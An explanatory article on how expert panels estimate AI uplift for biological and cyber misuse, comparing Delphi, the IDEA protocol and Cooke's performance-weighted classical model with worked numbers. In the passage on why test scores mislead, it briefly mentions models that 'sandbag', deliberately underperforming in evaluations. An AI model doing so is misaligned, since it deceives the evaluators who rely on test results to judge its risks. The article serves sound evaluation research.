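# Expert panels on AI capability uplift when AI specialists and domain scientists disagree

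## What uplift is, and why estimating it takes two kinds of expert

Capability uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available tools, such as search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. The term comes up mainly in discussions of misuse, where governments and AI companies want to know how much a given system would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Nobody can ethically test that on the real task, so expert panels often estimate the uplift instead, as a number or a range. Some panel members are AI specialists, who build, test or study AI systems. Others are domain scientists, such as virologists or cybersecurity researchers, who are experts in the field where someone would use the AI. When the two groups disagree, whoever convened the panel has to decide how to handle it.

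Organisations use the word "uplift" in different senses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments on AI use, compares several of them. RAND, an American research organisation, counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute applies the word to studies of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has applied it to the improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human user. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as what a user gains beyond conventional tools. Without a comparison to those tools, an AI system gets credit for information the user could have found in a library.

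### From a test score to harm

Four quantities are easy to confuse in arguments about uplift. A test score measures what a model does alone on a fixed set of tasks. Assisted performance is what a person achieves with the model. Uplift is the difference between assisted performance and what the same person would have achieved using every other resource but no AI. The change in risk is the extra harm expected as a result, which depends partly on factors unrelated to the model, such as how many people want to do the harmful thing.

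To separate these in an experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people working with their usual tools and no AI, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. They express uplift as a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. If 10 people in 100 finish a task unaided and 30 in 100 finish it with AI, the ratio is 3. The ratio is also 3 if the figures are 1 and 3 in 100, but then only 2 more people succeed, rather than 20. A panel therefore needs to know whether it is estimating a ratio or a difference. If nobody succeeds unaided but someone does with AI, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, though in a small trial one lucky success would be enough to produce an infinite ratio.

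Software development offers a harmless example of measuring uplift. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial with sixteen developers. The developers brought 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. They could use search engines either way, so the trial measured uplift over other tools. Economists who forecast the result expected AI to cut completion times by 39%, machine-learning experts expected 38%, and the developers themselves expected 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had cut completion times by 20%.

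The forecasters were optimistic because early-2025 models did well on coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and an earlier experiment had found a 56% speedup on a small, self-contained programming task. But predicting assisted performance also requires judging how well a model handles a million-line project with strict review standards. Predicting uplift requires judging how fast these particular developers work unaided as well, and people who have spent five years on a project tend to be fast. Whether the software's users end up better off, which is the harmless counterpart of a change in risk, is a further question, because extra code does little for them if the project is short of reviewers. The machine-learning experts, who are AI specialists, made less accurate forecasts than the developers, who knew the work, but one scored question is too few to rank anybody.

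Uplift figures also go out of date quickly. METR, the AI evaluation organisation behind the trial, began a second one with newer tools in August 2025. Among developers who returned from the first trial, it estimated that AI cut task times by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more (METR, 2026). METR considers this estimate unreliable and thinks it probably understates the speedup, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

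In biology there is a similar gap between performance on a computer and in the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, and a laboratory trial of 153 novices in which AI produced no significant gain on the main measure.

The step from uplift to risk has a simple formula behind it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one route of attack as

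expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The AI's contribution is this product with AI minus the same product without it, added up over all routes. Take some invented figures: 200 attempts a year, a 1% success rate and $1 million of damage per success give an expected harm of $2 million. If AI doubles the success rate, that becomes $4 million. If AI leaves the success rate alone but makes attempts so cheap that there are 600 of them, it becomes $6 million, though no single attempt is any likelier to work.

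P is often a product too, since many attacks have several phases that must all succeed. If three phases have success rates of 90%, 90% and 2%, the whole attack succeeds 1.6% of the time. An AI system that made both easy phases certain to succeed would raise this only to 2%, while one that only doubled the success rate of the hard phase would raise it to just over 3%. A model can therefore score very well on tests of the easy phases and add almost nothing to the attack's chance of success.

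### Who knows what

Identifying the 2% phase takes domain knowledge. Virologists and network defenders have watched projects stall and have a sense of where it happens, perhaps at a step that takes manual skill gained through practice or at a defence that holds however good the attacker's advice is. They also know how often good advice fails. For example, a cell culture can die of contamination even when the person followed every written instruction correctly. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study in which ten novices tried to make bacteria produce the insulin precursor proinsulin. It argues for describing how AI changes people's laboratory work instead of relying on a single yes-or-no test.

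AI specialists tend to know how fast the systems are changing. A biologist's experience with a chatbot that seemed useless a year ago is a poor guide to the current one. AI specialists also know why test scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. A score can be too low because the model's safeguards made it refuse, or because the testers gave it no software tools and too little computing time. Some models can also "sandbag", or deliberately perform below their ability during a test. A score can be too high if the test problems were in the model's training data, or if they are much tidier than real work.

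These are only tendencies. Some cybersecurity researchers build AI agents for a living, and some people know both fields well, though *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports from a workshop that such people are rare.

Most published studies include a third group, superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They usually know neither the AI nor the biology in depth, but are included for their skill at turning other people's evidence into probabilities. Most of the published comparisons are between domain scientists and superforecasters and do not separate out AI specialists, so a finding about how "experts" did against forecasters may be very weak evidence of how AI specialists would have done.

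### Why anyone asks a panel

Trials are the most direct evidence of uplift, but they are slow and hard to run. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies. The median study had 110 participants. Interviewees described models that changed during a study, and AI use so common in ordinary work that it was hard to define a control group. Three of the 16 studies they discussed will probably never be made public, for proprietary or security reasons.

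Historical records are even sparser. The catastrophes that worry regulators have not happened, so there are no cases to count. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, judged reports of incidents involving AI too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. Cyberattacks are common, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the portals tracking software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI played a part.

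Test scores, by contrast, are plentiful and easy to collect, but they are hard to convert into estimates of risk. Murray and colleagues use a panel to do this. They choose tasks of rising difficulty from a benchmark and, for each one, ask experts a question such as how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to a model could develop a certain type of malware, if this task is the hardest the model can solve. About five such answers give a rough curve from test score to probability. Every point on the curve is a human judgment that draws on both kinds of knowledge, since the expert has to imagine what else a model with that score could do and what would still stop the criminals.

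Regulation has added to the demand for such numbers. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to modelling and estimating each systemic risk they identify, and recognise that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached, and may use aggregate forecasts and surveys to do so. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define state-of-the-art risk modelling, and they see no consensus on it among researchers. This gap has had practical consequences since 2 August 2026, the date that Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives for the start of enforcement by the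 European Commission. A taskforce of signatories has considered combining different companies' forecasts into one industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds by harm. Anterola and colleagues summarise the catastrophic risks these laws concern as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Company policies differ from one another in what they measure. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber attacks depended on uplift and additional expected harm, while OpenAI's depended on what the model can do.

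### Ranges, calibration and pooling

Panellists usually give a range as well as a best guess. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. A virologist might say that between 5% and 30% of novices would finish a laboratory procedure with AI help, with a best guess of 12%, and that she is 80% confident in the range.

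Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often their predictions turn out true. If the virologist gives 80% ranges for 20 different quantities, about 16 of the true values should fall inside them. If only 9 do, she is overconfident, and if all 20 do, her ranges are probably too wide. Similarly, when a well-calibrated person gives each of many yes-or-no events a 70% chance, about seven in ten happen.

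Informativeness is how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a background range, such as 0% to 100%. Someone who always answers "10% to 90%" may be well calibrated but still of no use to a company deciding whether to release a model. An answer of "10% to 15%" is far more informative, but badly misleading if the truth is 40%. Measuring calibration takes a fair number of questions with known answers, and few such questions exist about uplift.

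Pooling means combining several people's estimates into one. Suppose that three domain scientists put the probability of some outcome at 2%, 3% and 5%, and two AI specialists put it at 40% and 60%. The mean is 22%, which is not close to anyone's estimate. The median, or middle value, is 5%. The usual argument for the median is that one extreme estimate has little effect on it. If the 60% became 95%, the mean would rise to 29% and the median would stay at 5%. On a panel with two camps, though, the median depends heavily on which camp has more members. If a third AI specialist who says 50% replaced the scientist who said 3%, the median would jump from 5% to 40% and the mean would rise from 22% to about 31%, even though the AI was the same.

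Averaging ranges causes the same difficulty. If a scientist's range is 1% to 5% and an AI specialist's is 40% to 60%, averaging the end points gives 20.5% to 32.5%, which contains no value either of them thought plausible. Averaging their full probability distributions gives a curve with two humps, so the disagreement at least stays visible.

There are four main views on how to handle a panel like this. Some people would have members discuss their estimates and revise them in private, then give every member equal weight. Supporters of the classical model, devised by the statistician Roger Cooke, would weight each member by measured accuracy on questions with known answers. Others would rely on forecasters with a proven record, who would treat what the specialists say as evidence. A fourth group would divide the question, so that AI specialists estimate what the system can do, domain scientists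 estimate what would follow from it, and a calculation combines the two.

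## The case for discussion followed by equal weights: Delphi and the IDEA protocol

If every panel member has equal weight, the organisers do not have to decide whether AI specialists or domain scientists understand uplift better. Supporters of equal weighting doubt that anyone could decide this in advance. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, cites research which found that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are very poor predictors of who will make good estimates. Past performance on closely related questions is a better predictor, but organisers rarely have that information, least of all for uplift.

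Arithmetic also supports equal weighting. Dalkey (1969) explains in *The Delphi Method* that the mean of a group's answers is never further from the truth than the individual answers are on average. Suppose three people estimate how many novices in 100 would finish a laboratory task with AI help, and they answer 5, 10 and 45. If the true number is 20, they are wrong by 15, 10 and 25, or about 17 on average, but their mean is exactly right because the errors cancel. If they answer 5, 10 and 12 instead, their mean is 9, which is wrong by 11, the same as their average individual error. So averaging is never worse, on average, than picking a member at random, but it is better only when some estimates are too high and others are too low.

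This helps a mixed panel if AI specialists tend to overestimate uplift and domain scientists tend to underestimate it. It doesn't help when both groups make the same mistake. In METR's first trial, for example, forecasters expected AI to save the developers time, and no method of averaging their forecasts would have given the right answer.

Discussion might help with shared mistakes, and it lets AI specialists and domain scientists fill the gaps in each other's knowledge. But people may defer to whoever is most senior or most forceful. Dalkey notes that the person who talks most has a lot of influence on a group's opinion, though how hard people push has very little correlation with how much they know. Keeping estimates anonymous prevents people from deferring to an estimate because of who gave it.

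### How Delphi works

Delphi came out of military research at RAND. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early experiment that RAND had kept secret for ten years. RAND asked a panel of experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to do irreparable damage to the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. So this was a mixed panel too, and its question required knowledge of both bomb damage and the American economy.

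In a Delphi study, experts answer a series of questionnaires without meeting. With each new questionnaire, the organisers show everyone the median of the previous answers and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of them, without names. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer lies outside the interquartile range to defend it or reconsider it. They pass the arguments on to the other experts, who can respond in the next round. The median of the last round becomes the group's answer, and the experts don't have to agree with it.

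Suppose eight panellists estimate how many novices in 100 would finish a task, and answer 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 30, 40 and 60. The median is 6.5 and the interquartile range is 3.5 to 35. The organisers would ask the four people outside that range, who said 2, 3, 40 and 60, for their reasons. These are likely to be the most sceptical domain scientists and the most impressed AI specialists.

In the bomb experiment, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, a factor of 100, and the last from 167 to 360, a factor of about two. Nobody could check the result, so the narrowing is no evidence that the final figures were accurate.

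The economists had more than half the seats on that panel, so the median had to fall within the range of their answers. Giving each panellist equal weight gives the fields equal weight only if they have equal numbers of seats.

### How the IDEA protocol works

Researchers in Australia developed the IDEA protocol after the government asked for help with biosecurity decisions. Its main difference from Delphi is that panel members talk to each other between their two estimates.

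Hemming and colleagues recommend panels of about 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, although they cite evidence that accuracy improves only slightly beyond 6 to 12. Members first investigate the question separately. They can consult anyone except each other, then submit private estimates. An analyst graphs the estimates under codenames. The members discuss the graph in a call, in a workshop or by email, while a facilitator picks out contrasting estimates and asks what could make the true value high or low. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the second estimates. The organisers hold back any background data until after the first round, because people tend to stay close to a figure they have just seen.

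The discussion is meant to share evidence, test people's reasoning and find out whether they have understood the question in the same way. It does not have to end in agreement. Checking that they understand the question in the same way matters a great deal for uplift, because two panellists may appear to disagree about AI when one is estimating a ratio and the other a difference. Discussion does reduce anonymity somewhat. Codenames hide whose estimate is whose on the graph, but the other members can often guess once somebody starts arguing for a number.

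For most quantities, IDEA panellists answer the same four-part question that Murray and colleagues ask about AI-assisted cyberattacks. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and then their confidence that the true value lies within the range. The best guess comes after the range because people who start with it tend to stay close to it when they choose the ends, which makes the range too narrow. Choosing the lowest value makes panellists think about why novices might fail even with AI help, and choosing the highest makes them think about why novices might succeed, before they commit to a best guess. The word "plausible" discourages useless ranges such as 0 to 100. Hemming and colleagues usually restrict the confidence to between 50% and 100%, because someone who is only 40% confident in a range thinks the truth is more likely to be outside it,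 which people rarely mean.

They also prefer to ask about frequencies, such as "how many novices out of 100", because people misread frequencies less often than probabilities. For a single event, such as a particular kind of attack happening next year, they leave out the fourth part, because the best guess is already a probability and most people find it hard to say how sure they are about a probability.

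### Rescaling the ranges and pooling them

Panellists choose their own confidence levels, so their ranges are not directly comparable. A range that someone is 60% sure of should be narrower than one she is 80% sure of. Hemming and colleagues rescale them all to the same level with a simple formula:

lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here L, B and U are the panellist's lowest value, best guess and highest value, C is their stated confidence, and S is the confidence level the analyst wants, usually 80% or 90%.

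Suppose a panellist gives a best guess of 10 and a range of 5 to 20, with 60% confidence in that range. To rescale the range to 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, or about 1.33. The best guess stays at 10, while the lower distance grows from 5 to 6.7 and the upper distance from 10 to 13.3, so the new range is about 3.3 to 23.3.

Now suppose the panel has two other members, and all three are estimating how many novices out of 100 would finish a task.

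| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Confidence | Range at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 | 10 | 20 | 60% | 3.3 to 23.3 |
| Expert B | 10 | 20 | 35 | 80% | 10 to 35 |
| Expert C | 1 | 3 | 6 | 50% | 0 to 7.8 |
| Panel mean | | 11 | | | 4.4 to 22.0 |

Expert C's lower end comes out at −0.2, which is impossible, so the analyst sets it to 0 and then averages each column. The panel's answer is a best guess of 11, with a range of 4.4 to 22.0.

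Hemming and colleagues cite a study in which asking people for a confidence level and then converting it to a different one made them less overconfident. The conversion is rough. If Expert A's beliefs followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, the correct multiplier would be about 1.52 and the range would be 2.4 to 25.2. Hemming and colleagues accept the inaccuracy because the rescaled ranges are mainly material for the discussion, and any expert who thinks the new range misrepresents their beliefs can change it in the second round.

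Averaging the ends of the ranges is harder to defend because it can hide disagreement. For example, Expert C's best guess of 3 lies outside the panel's range. For this reason, Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing everyone's final estimates next to the average. They also acknowledge that, in large comparisons using data from 73 expert panels, averaging the ends did poorly compared with fitting a probability distribution to each person's answers and averaging the distributions. They still average the ends because it is quick and the participants can understand it.

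### Tests of accuracy

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND tested Delphi on students, mainly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students could not answer the questions from memory but could make reasonable estimates. One question asked how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After the first round, the students saw the median and quartiles of their answers and answered again. Their answers moved a long way towards the middle. The group median improved more often than it worsened, but the overall improvement across 287 questions was small.

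Two of the experiments compared this kind of feedback with conversation. In one, each of two groups of five graduate students answered ten questions by questionnaire and ten in a meeting. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 of the 20 questions and the meetings on 7. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence.

In the other experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, again after seeing the median and quartiles, and a third time after talking in groups of two or three. The feedback made the overall median more accurate on 8 questions and less accurate on 4. The conversations made it more accurate on 9 and less accurate on 8.

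Dalkey also reports a study by Campbell in which graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 of them, and groups that could work however they liked were more accurate on 2. Campbell then had all the groups meet face to face and agree on new forecasts for some of the indices. The Delphi groups made their forecasts worse in 7 cases out of 9, while the other groups improved theirs in 6 out of 9.

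These results weaken the case for IDEA's discussion step. The experiment with 23 people had nearly the same design as IDEA, with private estimates before and after a conversation, and the conversation did about as much harm as good. But those students had only general knowledge to share, and the experimenters gave them no new information. An AI specialist and a virologist know very different things and can look up evidence between rounds, so they have much more to gain from talking.

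Some more favourable evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. A team tested the whole IDEA protocol there on geopolitical questions. Hemming and colleagues report that adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi procedure made the answers more accurate. They also report that members' past accuracy on similar questions helped to identify the most valuable members, which is an argument against equal weights when the organisers have such a record.

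In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a group of experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on Rib Reef, part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of them gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

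This is a big improvement, but nearly all of it came from one person's correction, and the median would have been 0.5 or less from the start. The example is good evidence that discussion catches gross errors, but much weaker evidence that it improves the judgment of people who already understand the question. Still, taking the median instead of talking would be risky on an uplift panel, because the one person with a very high estimate may be the only one who has used the latest model. Hemming and colleagues advise the facilitator to ask such people for their reasons, and to remove an estimate only if it is clearly and uncontroversially wrong.

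### Does agreement come from evidence or conformity?

The best-known attack on Delphi also came from RAND. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and related publications and recommended that companies and governments stop using the conventional method until experiments had shown that it worked.

Sackman thought that much of the agreement in Delphi studies was conformity. Showing panellists the median in effect tells them the "correct" answer. He noted that in Dalkey's experiments people converged just as much when they saw only the median as when they also saw reasons, which suggests that the reasons contributed little to the convergence. People who hold out also know they may have to repeat the questionnaire, which gives them a motive to give in.

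He compared Delphi to a psychology experiment from the 1930s. Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room with a point of light, which seems to drift when there is nothing else to see. People who watched alone gave very different estimates of how far it had moved. When they could hear each other's estimates, they agreed closely after a few rounds, although the light had not moved.

Sackman also doubted that Delphi respondents thought very hard. He timed himself on a 207-question study whose director had said it should take no more than an hour. It took him 65 minutes, or 19 seconds a question, and he told the director that he had no confidence in his answers. That is too little time to think through the phases of a cyberattack. He did not accept Campbell's comparison either. The groups that met in person had no chair and a fixed time for each topic, and Campbell never checked whether extending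 past trends would have beaten everyone.

Dalkey's data are evidence that conformity does not explain everything. How far students moved between rounds depended on how far their first answers were from the median, as Sackman would expect, but also on how far those answers were from the truth. The students did not know the truth, so their distance from it should have made no difference if they were only following the crowd. The most likely explanation is that students who had some knowledge were more willing to stick to their answers, which would also explain why the median tended to improve.

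Sackman was right, though, that agreement at the end of a Delphi study is poor evidence of accuracy. In most of the experiments that Dalkey (1968) summarised in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, the spread of answers shrank with every round. If the spread shrinks a lot while the median improves a little, the panel will look much more certain than it should. The first-round spread is also useful, because in the 1968 experiments the average error rose in proportion to it. A panel on uplift that started with answers from 2% to 60% and finished with 10% to 20% should publish both ranges.

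IDEA reduces the pressure to conform by allowing only one revision and not requiring consensus, but some pressure remains because experts see each other's estimates before answering again. Finding out whether a panel's judgments are good requires comparing them with facts. Sackman wanted this for Delphi, and Hemming and colleagues suggest giving experts carefully designed test questions when the answers to the real ones can't be checked.

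### A Delphi study of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from MIT and the University of Queensland with experts on AI risk. The study recruited 272 people in 37 countries, including AI researchers, technologists, policy advisers and governance specialists, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, one of which was the use of AI for cyberattacks or for developing or using weapons, including biological and chemical ones.

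Participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they said they knew about. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. In the second and third rounds, participants saw the distribution of everyone's answers, along with anonymous comments, and could change their own answers.

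The experts' mean estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks within five years was 21% if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The 95% confidence interval around the 21% runs from about 15% to 28%. It indicates how much the mean might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, but doesn't account for mistakes they all share.

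Saeri and colleagues warn that their participants are specialists in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters. They add that subject experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do in long-range forecasting. People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to take part. Of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form.

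The results pose further problems for a panel on uplift. Participants estimated the total harm from people using AI in these ways, without subtracting the harm the same people would have done with other tools. The category includes both a government building autonomous weapons and an individual misusing an ordinary chatbot, so two participants who gave the same figure may have had very different events in mind. The published averages also combine everyone who claimed relevant knowledge, so they do not show whether people who build AI systems answered differently from people who know about weapons or network defence.

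Saeri and colleagues report that after three rounds the experts still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophes, and suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together, might achieve more. The differences may have persisted because Sackman overestimated the group's pressure to conform, or because the researchers filled in participants' previous answers in the later rounds, which made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

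## The case for weighting experts by measured accuracy: Cooke's classical model

Sackman wanted someone to compare panels' judgments with facts, and Roger Cooke's classical model makes that comparison part of the panel's work. Members answer the questions the organisers care about, such as how many novices would finish a laboratory task with AI help. They also answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. The organisers score everyone on the seed questions and give the best scorers more weight in the panel's final answer.

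### Why test people who have good credentials?

Supporters of the classical model agree with supporters of equal weights that credentials don't show who makes good estimates, but they conclude that every expert should take a test.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects such as ice sheets and invasive fish. Of the 320 experts they scored, all established in their fields, only 87 (27%) passed a standard statistical test of whether their stated ranges fitted the facts. Colson and Cooke also looked for easier ways to identify accurate experts. In a review of six panels, however, experts' rankings of each other did not correlate with performance, and weighting experts by citations could make a panel very inaccurate.

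The classical model is attractive for a mixed panel because everyone takes the same test, so nobody has to rule on whether AI specialists or virologists understand uplift better. With equal weights, organisers can shift the result by inviting more people from one field. The classical model limits this because newcomers who score poorly get little or no weight.

The model also doesn't require experts to change their minds. Its aim is what Cooke calls "rational consensus", in which the members agree in advance how the organisers will combine their answers and accept the result as the panel's, while keeping their own opinions. This removes most of the pressure to conform that Sackman saw in Delphi.

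### The calibration score

Experts usually give three numbers for each question, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Suppose a virologist estimates the percentage of novices who would finish a procedure, and answers 5, 15 and 40. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below 5, an even chance that it is below 15, and a 5% chance that it is above 40.

The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If her probabilities are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in the next, 45% in the third and 5% in the highest. These expected shares are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts where the true answers to the seed questions actually fell, which gives the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄), and measures the mismatch with

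I(s,p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty bin adds nothing. The result is 0 if the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The analyst then multiplies it by 2N, where N is the number of seed questions, because the same mismatch is stronger evidence when it comes from more questions.

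If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N·I(s,p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, because the four shares add up to 1 and any three determine the fourth. The calibration score is the probability that this distribution produces a value at least as large as the expert's, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly through bad luck. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

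In this example, two experts each answer ten seed questions. For Expert A, the four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values, so the observed shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, and each inner bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. The four contributions sum to 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives about 0.89, which corresponds to a calibration score of about 0.83.

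For Expert B, the four bins contain 4, 1, 1 and 4 of the true values, so eight of the ten fall outside the ranges that were supposed to contain nine. Each outer bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.05) = 0.832, and each inner bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.45) = −0.150. The total is 1.363, and the statistic is about 27.3. The calibration score is about 0.000005, which means a perfectly calibrated person would do at least this badly about once in 200,000 attempts.

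Small differences between scores mean very little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that Expert A's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer bin. In their example, two experts give identical ranges on all ten questions, but one scores 0.83 and the other 0.39. They differ only in that the lower scorer's medians were exactly right on four questions. The model counts a true value equal to the median as being in the second bin, so the four exact medians made that expert's results look unevenly spread across the bins. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above a threshold, often 0.05, as good.

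Luck matters a lot when there are few seed questions. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, considered a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This expert has a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated one on ten seed questions, and a 24% chance on five. Early guidance recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 real questions.

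### The information score and the weights

Calibration alone would favour people who give very wide ranges. The model therefore has a second score, for how concentrated an expert's probabilities are compared with a background distribution, usually one that spreads probability evenly over a background range. For a single question it is

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

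where r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background range that the four bins take up. For a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100 as the background range. For other quantities, the usual choice is the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, plus 10% of its length at each end.

Suppose Expert A answers 10, 30 and 60. Her bins take up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the range, and her information score is 0.41. Expert B answers 20, 25 and 30, which puts 90% of his probability into a tenth of the range, and his score is 1.78. Someone who answered 5, 50 and 95 would score 0, because those answers match the background distribution. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the questions. This example assumes that the averages equal the scores given here.

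An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score, but it is zero if the calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. Expert A's product is 0.34 and Expert B's is about 0.000009, so A would have 99.997% of the weight even without a cut-off. B's far narrower ranges raise his information score, but not enough to make up for his low calibration score. According to Hanea and Nane, the information scores of 322 experts in earlier studies ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81, while calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands or millions.

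Information matters more when comparing two experts who are both reasonably well calibrated. Suppose a third expert, C, typically answers 15, 30 and 45, and the numbers of true values falling in the four ranges divided by C's answers are 1, 6, 2 and 1, from lowest to highest.

| | True values in each bin | Statistic | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
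|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 51% |
| Expert B | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 | 1.78 | 0.000009 | 0% |
| Expert C | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 49% |

C's calibration score is less than half of A's, but her ranges are narrower, so her weight is nearly as large as A's. The analyst then spreads the probability evenly within each bin to turn each person's quantiles into a full probability distribution, and takes a weighted average of the distributions. A thinks there is a 27.5% chance that more than 45% of novices would succeed, C thinks there is a 5% chance, and the panel's combined estimate is about one in six.

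The cut-off is there so that an expert who answers enough questions can expect the highest score only by stating their true beliefs. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three ways for the analyst to choose its level. One is to set it so low that every expert has some weight, and another is to use a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01. The third is to try different cut-offs, score each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the one that scores best. This last method typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

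The weighting can be drastic, as in a study of the American Great Lakes that Colson and Cooke describe. Nine experts estimated how much damage species that arrived in ships had done to fishing and other uses of the lakes. They also answered 13 seed questions about fish catches, angling and similar matters in 2006, for which government agencies had not yet published the figures. The expert with the narrowest ranges had a calibration score of about two in a billion. The expert with the widest ranges had the best score, 0.45, and received 65% of the weight. Another expert received the other 35%, and the remaining seven received none. The weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight combination of all nine. The two combinations gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were 34% wider on average.

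### Does the weighting improve the answers?

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. The comparison used the combined score, which is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in all but one study. In Colson and Cooke's later review the count was 31 of 33, because they used a version of the weights that varies from question to question. By 2022 Cooke had a larger set of 58 studies, and performance weights outperformed equal weights in 53.

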